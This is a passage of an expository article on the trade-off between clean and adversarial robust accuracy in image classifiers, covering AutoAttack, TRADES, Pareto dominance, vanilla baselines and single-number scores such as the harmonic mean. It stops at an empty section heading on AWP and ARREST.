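# Summarising the trade-off between accuracy and adversarial robustness with curve-based metrics

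## Clean accuracy, robust accuracy and why they conflict

Adversarial robustness is a machine-learning classifier's ability to keep labelling inputs correctly when someone deliberately makes small changes to them. An image classifier that recognises nearly every photograph in a test set may fail on all of them after changes too slight for a person to notice. Researchers can train classifiers to resist such changes, but the resistant classifiers usually make more mistakes on unaltered images. Comparing classifiers therefore involves two numbers for each, its accuracy on unaltered images and its accuracy on altered ones. Researchers have proposed various scores, areas and fitted curves to condense the two into one.

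### Attacks and the two accuracies

An adversarial example is an input designed to make a machine-learning system err. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) argue in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that a claim of robustness means little without a threat model, which states the attacker's goal, knowledge and capabilities. In the most common threat model, the attacker wants any wrong label, knows the classifier completely (the "white-box" setting), and may add to an input x a perturbation δ whose size, measured by a norm, does not exceed a perturbation budget ε. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single coordinate, so a budget of 8/255 lets the attacker shift every colour value in an image by up to 8 steps on the usual scale from 0 to 255. The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length of δ, so the attacker can make larger changes to a few pixels or smaller changes to many.

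For a classifier f and N test inputs xᵢ with true labels yᵢ, clean accuracy is the share of unmodified inputs that f labels correctly:

A(f) = (1/N) Σᵢ 1[f(xᵢ) = yᵢ]

The bracket equals 1 when the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise. Robust accuracy is the share that f still labels correctly whatever the attacker does within the budget:

R(f, ε) = (1/N) Σᵢ min over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of 1[f(xᵢ + δ) = yᵢ]

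A single successful perturbation makes the minimum 0. The attacker may also choose δ = 0, so an input that the classifier gets wrong without an attack also counts as a failure. Robust accuracy therefore never exceeds clean accuracy, and the two are equal at ε = 0. If a classifier labels 90 of 100 images correctly and an attacker can make it mislabel 35 of those 90, then A is 90% and R is 55%.

Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) note in *RobustBench* that computing the minimum exactly is intractable in general, and NP-hard even for networks with one layer. Evaluators instead run an attack, which searches for a perturbation that causes a misclassification. Such a perturbation may exist even if the search fails to find it, so the measured figure is an upper bound on the true robust accuracy, and a weak attack makes the classifier look more robust than it is.

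The standard answer to this problem is AutoAttack, introduced in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020). It runs four attacks in sequence, each on the inputs for which the earlier ones failed. The first two are versions of projected gradient descent (PGD), which raises the classifier's loss in repeated small steps and moves the input back inside the perturbation budget whenever a step leaves it. They use different loss functions and set their own step sizes. The third, FAB, looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label, and the fourth, Square Attack, queries the classifier without using its gradients. None of the four needs tuning for a new model. On more than 50 published classifiers, AutoAttack found a lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported in all but two cases, and for 13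 classifiers the drop was more than 10%. Croce and Hein present it as a minimal test for new defences, not as the strongest possible attack.

RobustBench is a public leaderboard that tests classifiers with AutoAttack at fixed budgets. The budgets are 8/255 in ℓ∞ and 0.5 in ℓ2 for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (small colour photographs in 10 and 100 classes), and 4/255 in ℓ∞ for ImageNet (larger photographs in 1,000 classes). RobustBench excludes classifiers that have zero gradients, behave randomly or run an optimisation loop on each input, because these features often obstruct the attack without making the classifier more robust. An early version of the site lists an ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 network with 94.78% clean accuracy and 0.00% robust accuracy.

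### Adversarial training and its price

The main remedy is adversarial training, which Madry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, treated as a min-max problem:

min over θ of the average of { max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) }

Here θ is the network's weights, L is the loss, and the average is over the training data. The attacker maximises the loss in the inner problem, and the defender minimises the resulting average in the outer one. In practice, the algorithm alternates between the two. It runs PGD on a batch of training images to find perturbations that raise the loss, then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the perturbed images.

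The size of the loss in clean accuracy depends on the baseline. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, compared 186 robust models from RobustBench with undefended networks of the same or a closely related architecture. The robust models' clean accuracy was lower on average by 7.6 percentage points on CIFAR-10 in ℓ∞, 3.5 on CIFAR-10 in ℓ2, 17.5 on CIFAR-100 and 8.5 on ImageNet. Bunzel had to substitute a related architecture for 94 of the models. With exact matches only, the CIFAR-100 gap falls to 14.0 points and the others barely change.

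Better methods and larger models have raised both clean and robust accuracy. The network of Madry and colleagues had 87.14% clean and 44.04% robust accuracy on the early leaderboard, while the most robust CIFAR-10 model in Bunzel's ℓ∞ comparison, a much larger network, reaches 93.6% and 75.28%. The two accuracies conflict when one tries to raise either with the method and resources held fixed.

### Where the conflict comes from

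Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split the errors of a classifier under attack into two parts:

robust error = natural error + boundary error

Natural error, 1 − A, is the share of inputs that the classifier gets wrong without any perturbation. Boundary error, A − R, is the share that it gets right but that lie within ε of its decision boundary, so a permitted perturbation can push them across.

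The equation alone does not imply a conflict. One arises when the boundary cannot move away from some inputs without misclassifying others. Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with points spread evenly along a line, where the true label flips every ε. A classifier that follows every flip has no natural error, but every point is close enough to a flip for a perturbation to change the classifier's answer, so its robust error is 100%. A classifier that always answers "positive" is wrong on half the points, but no perturbation can change its answer, so its robust error is also 50%, the lowest achievable on this problem.

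*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) gives an example in which a small perturbation reverses a highly predictive feature. The label y is +1 or −1. One input coordinate, the strong one, is also +1 or −1 and equals the label 95% of the time. Each of d weak coordinates follows a normal distribution with mean ηy and standard deviation 1, where η is small. If d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, a single weak coordinate predicts the label barely better than a coin toss, but the average of all 10,000 has mean 0.03y and standard deviation 0.01, so its sign matches the label 99.87% of the time. An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.06 can shift every weak coordinate by 0.06 against the label. This moves the mean of the average to −0.03y, and the accuracy of a classifier that relies on the average falls to 0.13%. A shift of 0.06 cannot change the sign of the strong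 coordinate, so a classifier that uses only that sign scores 95% with or without the attack.

Tsipras and colleagues prove that, at this budget, any classifier with clean accuracy of at least 1 − δ has robust accuracy of at most 19δ, where δ is an error rate, not a perturbation. Robust accuracy is therefore at most 19% when clean accuracy is 99%, and at most 76% when clean accuracy is 96%. The bound holds for the data distribution itself, so more training data would not raise it.

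Real images seem to contain features of this kind. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) tests this with a training set in which each image is slightly perturbed towards a new class and labelled as that class, while its robust features still match the original class. Networks trained on this set still did well on the ordinary test set. Fragile features were therefore enough for clean accuracy, and adversarial training discourages a network from using them.

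### Moving along the trade-off with TRADES

Zhang and colleagues turned their decomposition into a training method, TRADES, which minimises the average of

L(f(x), y) + β · max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(f(x), f(x + δ))

The first term pushes the classifier towards correct labels. The second does not use the label and penalises any change of prediction within the budget, which pushes the boundary away from the data. The weight β (1/λ in the original paper) sets the balance between them. It is a trade-off setting, a choice that moves a method from one operating point (a classifier's pair of clean and robust accuracies) to another.

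On CIFAR-10, with a mid-sized network, β = 0.1 gave 91.31% clean and 26.53% robust accuracy; β = 1 gave 87.01% and 44.68%; and β = 5 gave 81.72% and 50.64%. From β = 0.1 to β = 5, natural error rose from 8.69% to 18.28%, while boundary error fell from 64.78% to 31.08%. The gain in robust accuracy per point of clean accuracy lost was much smaller at the high end of this range. Raising β from 0.1 to 0.2 lowered clean accuracy by 1.75 points and raised robust accuracy by 11.18, whereas raising it from 4 to 5 lowered clean accuracy by 1.18 points and raised robust accuracy by 0.39, about the size of the variation that the paper reports for that measurement.

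These robust accuracies come from a 20-step PGD attack and are probably too high. A larger TRADES network with β = 6 scored 56.61% under that attack in the original paper, but 53.08% on RobustBench under AutoAttack, which is a stronger attack. *Splitting the Difference on Adversarial Training* (2023) still reports a trade-off in the same direction under AutoAttack, with clean accuracy falling as robust accuracy rose across a range of TRADES weights.

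### How far the conflict is unavoidable

On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the same sweep from β = 0.1 to 5 raised robust accuracy from 91.09% to 95.65% and lowered clean accuracy by only a quarter of a point. The size of the trade-off therefore appears to depend on the data. Mousavi Hosseini, Abouei and Rohban (2021), in *The Interplay between Distribution Parameters and the Accuracy-Robustness Tradeoff in Classification*, analysed this dependence for two classes that each follow a Gaussian distribution. When the classes are equally frequent, the most accurate classifier is also the most robust one only under a symmetry condition that they consider very unlikely in practice. When the most accurate and most robust classifiers differ, the loss of clean accuracy is at worst of order ε², which is tiny when the perturbation budget ε is small. If real data behaved similarly, much of the observed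 loss would come from training methods and limited samples. The amount of training data also matters. Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training raised clean accuracy when training examples were scarce, most clearly on MNIST, and lowered it once they were plentiful.

The trade-off also depends on the class of models, since a rigid classifier may be unable to form a boundary that is both accurate and robust. In *On the Tradeoff between Robustness and Geometric Accuracy in Adversarial Training*, Morris, Murray and Stinson (October 2026) studied two-class problems in which the classifier may have any shape. They compared the best robust classifier with the Bayes classifier, which makes the fewest errors on clean inputs. Under regularity conditions on the data, the two differ by at most a constant times √ε, or a constant times ε if the Bayes boundary is smooth.

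"Accuracy" here means the greatest distance the decision boundary has moved, not the share of correct labels, so this does not cap the loss of accuracy in the usual sense. Moving the boundary causes many errors where many inputs lie near it and none where there are no inputs. In the smooth case, the constant also grows in proportion to the number of input coordinates, which is 3,072 for a CIFAR-10 image.

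*Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks* (Zhang, Peng and Yang, November 2026) does deal with misclassification. It measures a classifier's excess error, both clean and under attack, against the Bayes classifier's clean error. To within a factor of two, the excess error under attack equals the excess clean error plus the probability that an input lies within the attack's reach of a change of label. The paper also derives the best attainable error under attack for a given cap on excess clean error, and identifies ranges of attack size in which a classifier that learns at the best possible rate on clean inputs must learn at a worse rate under attack. These rates describe how errors shrink as samples grow and budgets fall. The number of percentage points a particular network will lose on CIFAR-10 still has to be measured.

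### Two different curves

Writers often use "robustness curve" or "accuracy–robustness curve" without saying which of two quite different plots they mean.

| | Accuracy–perturbation curve | Trade-off curve |
|---|---|---|
| Horizontal axis | Perturbation budget ε | Clean accuracy |
| Vertical axis | Accuracy under attack at that budget | Robust accuracy |
| Held fixed | The classifier | The budget |
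| Each point is | One budget | One classifier or one setting |

*Adversarial Robustness Curves* (2019) calls the accuracy–perturbation curve a "robustness curve", and *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) calls it a "robustness–perturbation curve". *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) uses "robustness curves" for both this plot and a second one. For the trade-off curve, *Architecture Selection via the Trade-off Between Accuracy and Robustness* (2019) varies the weight between clean and adversarial loss and plots the losses instead of accuracies. *MixedNUTS* (Bai et al., 2024) plots robust accuracy against clean accuracy. Its method blends a robust classifier with an accurate one and can move along the curve without retraining, whereas TRADES needs a new network trained for each value of β.

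The example of Tsipras and colleagues shows how accuracy–perturbation curves relate to a trade-off plot. The averaging classifier's curve starts at 99.87% and falls to 97.7% at a budget of 0.01, 50% at 0.03 and 0.13% at 0.06. The single-coordinate classifier's curve stays at 95% for every budget below 1. The two curves cross near 0.014. Each classifier's point on a trade-off plot gives its accuracy at zero and at the chosen budget. At a budget of 0.06, the points are (99.87, 0.13) and (95, 95). Neither classifier is better on both measures, and choosing between such points is a separate problem. At 0.01, the points are (99.87, 97.7) and (95, 95), so the averaging classifier is better on both.

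A trade-off curve thus applies to only one budget, and the same set of classifiers may show a sharp conflict at one value of ε and none at another. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) suggests that the trade-off between clean and robust accuracy may just be a result of different models being most robust at different budgets, since clean accuracy is robust accuracy at a budget of zero.

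## Why two operating points may not be comparable

At a fixed perturbation budget, each classifier has one operating point, and two such points may have no natural order. Where they do have one, the order may reflect how the researchers trained the classifiers more than which methods they used.

### Dominance

Take two classifiers f and g, tested at the same budget. f dominates g if

A(f) ≥ A(g) and R(f) ≥ R(g), with at least one of the two strictly greater.

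A classifier with 90% clean accuracy and 50% robust accuracy dominates one with 88% and 50%, because it is more accurate on clean inputs and equally robust. Compared with a classifier at 92% and 47%, it is more robust but less accurate on clean inputs, so neither dominates the other and the two are incomparable. *Multi-Objective Archiving* (Li, López-Ibáñez and Yao, 2023), a review of optimisation with several goals, describes dominance as a partial order, meaning that it ranks some pairs but not others.

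*Tuning for Two Adversaries* (2025) applies dominance to clean and robust accuracy but omits the strict inequality from its formula. As written, the formula makes every classifier dominate itself, so the Pareto frontier (the operating points that no point in the set dominates) would be empty.

Incomparable pairs occur even in tightly controlled experiments. In *FastAT Benchmark*, Pan and Yao (2026) trained about twenty adversarial training methods, most of them designed to need little compute, with the same network, schedule and data. In their average results on CIFAR-10, three of 21 methods are not dominated by any other: plain PGD training at (85.35, 44.33), a method called GAT at (85.10, 49.15), and PGD training with averaged weights at (82.36, 50.49). The same is true of five of 21 methods on CIFAR-100 and seven of 20 on Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes.

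Dominance ignores the size of a difference. GAT has 0.25 points lower clean accuracy than plain PGD training and 4.82 points higher robust accuracy, so neither dominates the other. Most users would probably choose GAT, but to do so they must decide how to weigh clean accuracy against robust accuracy. The 0.25-point difference is also not much larger than the variation between training runs (a standard deviation of about 0.14), so a few more runs might show that GAT dominates.

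### A method is a set of points

A training method can usually reach many operating points, because it has at least one trade-off setting, but papers tend to report only one. According to *Once-for-All Adversarial Training* (2020), most defences fix the balance between accuracy and robustness with a coefficient chosen in advance, typically a default value, and researchers then compare models trained at that setting. *SORA* (2026) still follows this practice, running TRADES in all its experiments with β = 6, the value that the inventors of TRADES recommend.

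An invented example shows what can go wrong. Suppose that two methods can each reach four operating points:

| | First setting | Second setting | Third setting | Fourth setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method 1 (clean, robust) | (84, 52) | (86, 50) | (88, 46) | (90, 40) |
| Sum for method 1 | 136 | 136 | 134 | 130 |
| Method 2 (clean, robust) | (86, 53) | (88, 51) | (90, 47) | (92, 41) |
| Sum for method 2 | 139 | 139 | 137 | 133 |

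Method 2 is more robust at every clean accuracy that both methods reach, by 3 percentage points at 86%, 5 at 88% and 7 at 90%. Li and colleagues extend dominance to sets, so that one set dominates another if every point in the second is dominated by a point in the first. Method 2 dominates method 1 in this sense, because its point (86, 53) dominates method 1's first two points, (88, 51) dominates the third and (90, 47) dominates the fourth.

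Suppose one paper reports method 1 at (84, 52) and another reports method 2 at (92, 41). Neither point dominates the other. Method 1 has the higher sum of the two accuracies, 136 to 133, and the higher harmonic mean.

There are 16 ways to report one point for each method. In seven of them, method 2's point dominates method 1's, and in the other nine the points are incomparable. Method 1 has the higher sum in three of those nine, all with method 2 reported at (92, 41). The choice of setting can affect the sum more than the choice of method does, because the sum varies by 6 points within either method but differs by only 3 between the methods at corresponding settings.

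Comparing the methods at equal clean accuracy would avoid the error, but when two papers each publish one point, nothing ensures that the points have the same clean accuracy. Some scores address this by fitting a curve to each method and integrating the gap between the curves.

### What moves the reported point

The most obvious influence on the operating point is the loss weight, such as β in TRADES. *Sample-wise Adaptive Weighting for Transfer Consistency in Adversarial Distillation* (2025) trains a network to imitate a robust teacher and varies the weight on clean images. Small weights raised clean accuracy modestly and barely reduced robustness, while very large ones substantially reduced robust accuracy. The paper recommends a moderate value, which already involves a judgement about how to balance clean and robust accuracy.

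Two methods with the same weight can sit at different points on the trade-off, because their weights multiply different terms. *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry* (Wang and Liu, 2025) uses default weights of 6 for TRADES and 1 for its own method.

Researchers can also train against a larger perturbation budget than the one they test with. *Balance, Imbalance, and Rebalance* (2023) does this in a study of robust overfitting, in which robust accuracy on test images falls as adversarial training continues. In one experiment on CIFAR-10, the attacker's budget grows partway through training, after a cut in the learning rate, while the test budget stays at 8/255:

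| Later training budget | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 10/255 | 80.66 | 50.89 |
| 12/255 | 78.17 | 50.99 |
| 14/255 | 73.92 | 50.28 |
| 16/255 | 69.51 | 49.58 |

Changing a method's setting does not always trade one accuracy for the other. Going from 10/255 to 12/255 lowers clean accuracy by 2.49 points and raises robust accuracy by 0.10 points. Beyond 12/255 both accuracies fall, so the network trained at 12/255 dominates the two below it in the table.

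The paper's own method, ReBAT, reduces overfitting with a gentler cut in the learning rate and a loss term that keeps the network's predictions close to those made with a running average of its weights. A variant also trains against a stronger adversary, with a budget of 10/255, after the first cut. Wang and Liu compared the two versions on CIFAR-10, using PreActResNet-18, a fairly small network. At the best checkpoint, the stronger adversary lowered clean accuracy from 82.09% to 77.57% and raised AutoAttack accuracy only from 50.72% to 50.91%. On the 10,000 test images, that is about 450 more mistakes on clean images and 19 more correct answers under attack, so neither version formally dominates the other.

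The clean accuracy lost per point of robust accuracy gained varies a good deal between experiments. Wang and Liu's figures imply a loss of about 24 points per point gained. In the original paper, the same network's clean and robust accuracy go from (81.86, 51.13) to (78.71, 51.49), a loss of about 9 points per point gained, though the stronger variant also used a slightly different cut in the learning rate. For a larger network, WideResNet-34-10, the paper reports a loss of 3.60 points for a gain of 0.02. On CIFAR-100, the version without the stronger adversary is better on both measures, at (56.13, 27.60) against (52.44, 27.49).

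The two papers also judge the trade-off differently. *Balance, Imbalance, and Rebalance* presents the variant as more robust, with some loss of clean accuracy. Wang and Liu advise against the stronger adversary because it lowers both the mean and the harmonic mean of the two accuracies.

Checkpoint selection can move the point just as far without any change to the training run. With ordinary PGD training on PreActResNet-18, the checkpoint that did best against a PGD attack on validation images scored (81.61, 47.51), and the final checkpoint scored (84.67, 42.31). For TRADES, the best and final checkpoints scored (80.45, 48.09) and (82.89, 46.40). If both methods use their best checkpoints, PGD training is more accurate and TRADES is more robust. If PGD training uses its best checkpoint and TRADES its final one, TRADES is more accurate and PGD training is more robust. ReBAT's point hardly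 moves, from (81.86, 51.13) to (81.91, 51.22), so a method that does not overfit has less to gain from a good selection rule.

Researchers usually keep the checkpoint with the highest accuracy under PGD. Wang and Liu, Pan and Yao, and *Balance, Imbalance, and Rebalance* all follow some version of this rule. Because the rule doesn't take clean accuracy into account, it favours the robust end of the range of trade-offs reached during a training run.

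Other training details also vary widely. In *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training*, Pang, Yang and colleagues (2020) tabulated the settings of 21 published methods and found training lengths from 30 to 300 epochs and three common values of weight decay, a penalty on large weights. A slight change in weight decay alone could lower robust accuracy by more than 7 points, a bigger difference than many of the improvements that papers attribute to new methods.

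They also tested a trick that stops the PGD attack early when generating training examples. One version raised a ResNet-18's clean accuracy from 82.52% to 86.56% and lowered its robust accuracy under AutoAttack from 48.51% to 46.04%. Under a 10-step PGD attack, the same change lowered robust accuracy only from 53.58% to 53.22%. An evaluation with PGD alone would have shown a gain of about 4 points in clean accuracy with almost no loss of robustness.

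Changing the architecture or adding training data can improve both clean and robust accuracy. With the same training recipe, Pang and colleagues obtained (82.52, 48.51) from ResNet-18 and (86.07, 52.19) from the larger WideResNet-34-10. A new method tested on the larger network would therefore dominate an old one tested on the smaller, even if the new method contributed nothing. How two methods compare can also depend on the architecture. *Standard-Deviation-Inspired Regularization for Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2024) adds a term to TRADES. On WideResNet-34-10, the new version dominates the old, with (85.37, 54.21) against (84.70, 53.07). On ResNet-18, the two are incomparable, with (82.04, 50.80) for the new version and (82.65, 48.96) for the old.

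Pan and Yao describe the mixture of architectures, training settings and extra data on public leaderboards as a "crisis of comparability". Some leading models train on hundreds of millions of synthetic images, which Pan and Yao worry may blur the line between training and test sets. Their benchmark therefore fixes the architecture and training settings and bans outside data. This makes false dominance less likely, but the methods still differ in clean accuracy, so many pairs in the results remain incomparable. A shared setup may also suit some methods better than others, and Pang and colleagues warn that poor settings can hide a real improvement.

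### Measuring the cost against ordinary classifiers

Another way to make robust models comparable is to measure each against a classifier trained without any defence. Bunzel's VanillaBench does this for 186 models on four RobustBench tracks. For a robust model with clean accuracy a and a non-robust ("vanilla") reference with accuracy r, the gap is

Δ = a − r,

so a negative gap is a loss of clean accuracy. Bunzel takes several references from the leaderboards of Papers with Code, a site that collects published results: the best vanilla model, the median model, the median of the top ten, and the best model available by the year in which the robust model appeared. The last reference is the matched architecture behind the gaps given earlier. The average gaps, in percentage points, are:

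| | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ | ImageNet, ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust models | 98 | 20 | 38 | 30 |
| Mean clean accuracy (%) | 87.49 | 91.79 | 66.61 | 73.12 |
| Mean robust accuracy (%) | 53.44 | 76.36 | 32.12 | 46.69 |
| Gap to best vanilla model | −12.01 | −7.71 | −29.47 | −17.88 |
| Gap to best by year | −11.92 | −7.70 | −29.40 | −17.76 |
| Gap to top-ten median | −11.79 | −7.50 | −27.19 | −16.73 |
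| Gap to median | −11.41 | −7.11 | −24.34 | −9.48 |
| Gap to matched architecture | −7.59 | −3.50 | −17.47 | −8.52 |

Some of the paper's figure captions contradict its tables. One caption lists the maximum clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 as 64%, but the tables list a mean of 87.49%.

The accuracy lost to robustness on ImageNet is 18 points if the reference is the best vanilla model and 9 if it is the median one. The best reaches 91.0% and the median 82.6%, on a leaderboard whose 105 entries go down to 38.1%. On CIFAR-10 the two differ by only 0.6 points, so the choice of reference hardly matters. Matching models by year changes little on any track, because the best vanilla models appeared early and kept their lead.

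These references are useful for different questions. Someone choosing a classifier for a product may want to know how much less accurate a robust model is than the best one available. Someone studying adversarial training wants to know how much accuracy a given network loses when trained that way, so the reference should have the same architecture.

The choice of reference can also affect the ranking. Subtracting the same reference from every model on a track preserves their order by clean accuracy, but subtracting one matched to each model's architecture may not. On CIFAR-100, Bunzel's reference is 80.75% for WideResNet-28-10 and 72.92% for PreActResNet-18. A robust WideResNet with 65% clean accuracy would have a gap of −15.75, while a robust PreActResNet with 60% would have a smaller gap of −12.92 despite being less accurate.

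Matching by architecture is difficult because many of the networks have no published vanilla accuracy. About half the matches therefore use proxies, the related architectures mentioned earlier. All 30 ImageNet matches are exact, compared with 41 of 96 on CIFAR-10 in ℓ∞, 9 of 20 in ℓ2 and 10 of 38 on CIFAR-100.

WideResNet-70-16 is a common choice for robust models, but its vanilla reference is a proxy, the much smaller WideResNet-40-8, which reaches 95.34% on CIFAR-10. The most robust ℓ2 model has 95.51% clean accuracy, so it appears to beat its vanilla counterpart by 0.17 points. A vanilla WideResNet-70-16 might well be more accurate than the proxy, and on the ℓ2 track, no robust model whose vanilla reference has exactly the same architecture matches that reference's accuracy.

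A more serious problem is that the comparison for the most robust CIFAR-100 model probably uses a reference from the wrong dataset. That model has 75.13% clean accuracy and a stated gap of −20.21 points to its proxy, which implies a reference accuracy of 95.34%. This is the accuracy of WideResNet-40-8 on CIFAR-10, and it is far above the 80.75% that Bunzel lists for WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-100. If other models with the same proxy share the error, the average gap of −17.47 points overstates the loss of clean accuracy. The average of about −14 points over exact matches is safer in this respect but covers only ten models.

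Even an exact match between a robust model and its vanilla reference controls only for architecture. For ImageNet, Bunzel uses vanilla networks trained with their original recipes, although the same software library offers versions trained with improved ones. Using these stronger references would make the gaps larger. About a quarter of the robust CIFAR models in the ℓ∞ tracks also use extra data, which further complicates the comparison.

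### The case against a single score

The gap Δ measures only the accuracy given up for robustness. Bunzel reports robust accuracy beside it but does not combine the two, arguing that the trade-off is two-dimensional and "any scalarization hides information". With equal weights, for instance, (90, 50) and (80, 60) both average 70. Bunzel recommends plotting the models by clean and robust accuracy and judging each by its position on both axes.

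Users' needs lend some support to this view. *Once-for-All Adversarial Training* notes that requirements for standard and robust accuracy can vary with context and over time. A published score applies one preference between them to all readers, including those who would have chosen another.

But people who rank or select models still have to choose. A leaderboard needs an order, a training run has to end with one checkpoint, and a company deploys one classifier at a time. VanillaBench selects the ten most robust models on each track by AutoAttack accuracy, in effect using a single score that gives clean accuracy no weight. *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning* (2025) extracts the trade-off frontiers, then reduces them to areas to compare fine-tuning strategies. *Adversarial Finetuning with Latent Representation Constraint to Mitigate Accuracy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2023) uses both a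 sum and a distance from a fitted curve. If no score is published, readers have to choose for themselves and may look at only one column of the table.

Li and colleagues accept that reducing a set of points to one number loses information, so this reply does not show that a score keeps the information Bunzel wants to keep. They ask only that the score never rank a better set below a worse one. One set is better than another if it matches or beats every point of the other and the reverse is not true. A stricter version requires the score to rank the better set higher.

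For two single classifiers, the sum of the accuracies meets even the stricter condition, because raising either accuracy raises the sum. The invented example went wrong by using the sum at one point of each method to compare the methods as a whole. Method 2 was better as a set, but its reported point had the lower sum. A score computed from one operating point can therefore rank methods in the wrong order even if it respects dominance between individual classifiers.

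## Scores computed from a single operating point

The simplest scores average a classifier's clean accuracy A and its robust accuracy R at one perturbation budget. Every average in common use goes up when either accuracy goes up, so a classifier that dominates another also scores higher. When neither dominates, the ranking depends on how large a gain in clean accuracy is needed to offset a one-point loss in robust accuracy under the chosen average.

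### The averages in use

| Score | Formula | Published names |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | A + R | Sum |
| Mean | (A + R)/2 | Mean |
| Weighted mean | (1 − p)A + pR, with p from 0 to 1 | – |
| Geometric mean | √(AR) | ART score (with another measure of robustness in place of R) |
| Harmonic mean | 2AR/(A + R) | Harmonic Robustness Score (HRS), Natural-Robustness Ratio (NRR) |

The mean of clean and robust accuracy is half their sum, so both give the same ranking. The weighted mean, with weight p on robust accuracy, equals clean accuracy at p = 0, the ordinary mean at p = 0.5 and robust accuracy at p = 1.

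The harmonic mean of clean and robust accuracy has two names, HRS and NRR, because two groups proposed it separately. Devaguptapu, Agarwal and colleagues (2020) introduced HRS in *On Adversarial Robustness* to compare network architectures, and chose the harmonic mean because it drops sharply when either accuracy is very low. Gowda, Zonooz and Arani (2024) introduced the same formula under the name NRR in *Conserve-Update-Revise to Cure Generalization and Robustness Trade-off in Adversarial Training*. Despite its name, NRR is an average of the two accuracies, not a ratio.

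Recent papers on adversarial training often report both the mean and NRR, including Wang and Liu (2025) and *Robust Alignment* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026). *Improving the Robustness/Accuracy Tradeoff Against Adversarial Attacks Using Information Bottleneck Distillation* (Takahashi, Takeishi and colleagues, 2026) uses only the harmonic mean, on the grounds that it penalises models that trade robustness for higher clean accuracy.

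The geometric mean comes from work on certified training, which produces networks whose robustness can be proved. In *Adaptive Certified Training*, Nurlanov, Schmidt and Bernard (2023) define the ART score as the square root of clean accuracy times the average certified radius, which is the average size of perturbation proved harmless. They divide the radius by a chosen maximum, so its scale is partly arbitrary. Multiplying every radius by c multiplies every ART score by √c, so the ranking doesn't change.

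Rescaling the radii can change which model has the higher sum of accuracy and radius. Suppose one model has an accuracy of 0.80 and a radius of 0.10, and another has 0.70 and 0.18. The first has the higher sum, 0.90 to 0.88, but if both radii double, the second does, 1.06 to 1.00. The second model has the higher ART score in both cases. The ART ranking can still depend on the chosen maximum radius, because that maximum also caps each input's radius, and changing a cap does more than rescale the average. Robustness to rescaling is also no reason to prefer the geometric mean for A and R, which are both percentages of the same test set.

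### What one point of robust accuracy is worth

A score's exchange rate is the number of points of clean accuracy that it treats as worth one point of robust accuracy. For small changes, it is the score's rate of increase with R divided by its rate of increase with A. For the harmonic mean H, these rates are

∂H/∂R = 2A²/(A + R)² and ∂H/∂A = 2R²/(A + R)²,

and dividing one by the other gives (A/R)². The same calculation gives A/R for the geometric mean, 1 for the sum and the mean, and p/(1 − p) for the weighted mean.

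For a network with clean accuracy A = 85.57 and robust accuracy R = 54.04, one more point of R raises the harmonic mean by about 0.75, and one more point of A raises it by about 0.30. One robust point therefore counts as much as about 2.5 clean points in the harmonic mean, and about 1.6 in the geometric mean.

Robust accuracy never exceeds clean accuracy, so neither of these rates can fall below 1. Although both formulas are symmetric in A and R, in practice they always give robustness at least as much weight as the sum does, and that weight grows as R falls relative to A. Wang and Liu's best PreActResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 has (A, R) = (82.63, 51.00), where the harmonic mean's exchange rate is 2.6. Their best on CIFAR-100 has (56.84, 27.68), where the rate is 4.2. The harmonic mean therefore weights robustness much more heavily on the harder dataset, although nobody has argued that robustness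 matters more there.

When R is very small, the harmonic mean is close to 2R, so clean accuracy barely affects it. Devaguptapu and colleagues applied HRS to networks without adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, their ten networks had clean accuracies from 93% to 98% and robust accuracies from 3% to 26% under a PGD attack. Ranking them by HRS gave the same order as ranking them by robust accuracy alone.

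Large perturbation budgets have the same effect. *New Paradigm of Adversarial Training* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tested ordinary PGD training and TRADES at 32/255, four times the usual budget. PGD training scored (82.92, 0.39) and TRADES (79.67, 1.19). PGD training has the higher mean, 41.7 to 40.4, but the harmonic mean of TRADES is three times as high, 2.35 to 0.78. Both networks fail on almost every attacked image, so the threefold difference is a poor guide to their usefulness.

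Percentage gains in the harmonic mean can mislead for this reason. At the same budget, the paper's method raised average clean accuracy from 80.99% to 84.18% and average robust accuracy from 0.74% to 6.02%, which it reports as a 10.4% gain in the arithmetic mean and a 663.2% gain in the harmonic mean (NRR). The robust figures may also be too high, because the attacker in these tests does not know the classifier's last step, which maps extra "dummy" classes back to the real ones.

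Devaguptapu and colleagues also offer a weighted harmonic mean for users who care more about one accuracy:

HRS_β = (β² + 1)AR/(β²A + R)

β is described as the importance of robust accuracy relative to clean accuracy, but setting β = 1 does not make a point of each equally valuable, because one point of robust accuracy R is worth β²(A/R)² points of clean accuracy A. At 85.57% clean and 54.04% robust accuracy, equal value requires β = 0.63, and the required β changes with the operating point. The weighted mean is easier to interpret because its exchange rate between the two accuracies is the same everywhere.

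These differences show up in the lines of equal score on a plot of robust accuracy R against clean accuracy A. The lines are straight for the sum, with slope −1, and for the weighted mean, with slope −(1 − p)/p. For the geometric and harmonic means they are curves that flatten to the right, so each further point of clean accuracy makes up for a smaller loss of robustness. A classifier with perfect clean accuracy would need a robust accuracy of 39.6% to match the network at (85.57, 54.04) on the sum, 46.2% on the geometric mean and 49.5% on the harmonic mean.

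### A reversal: AWP and ARREST

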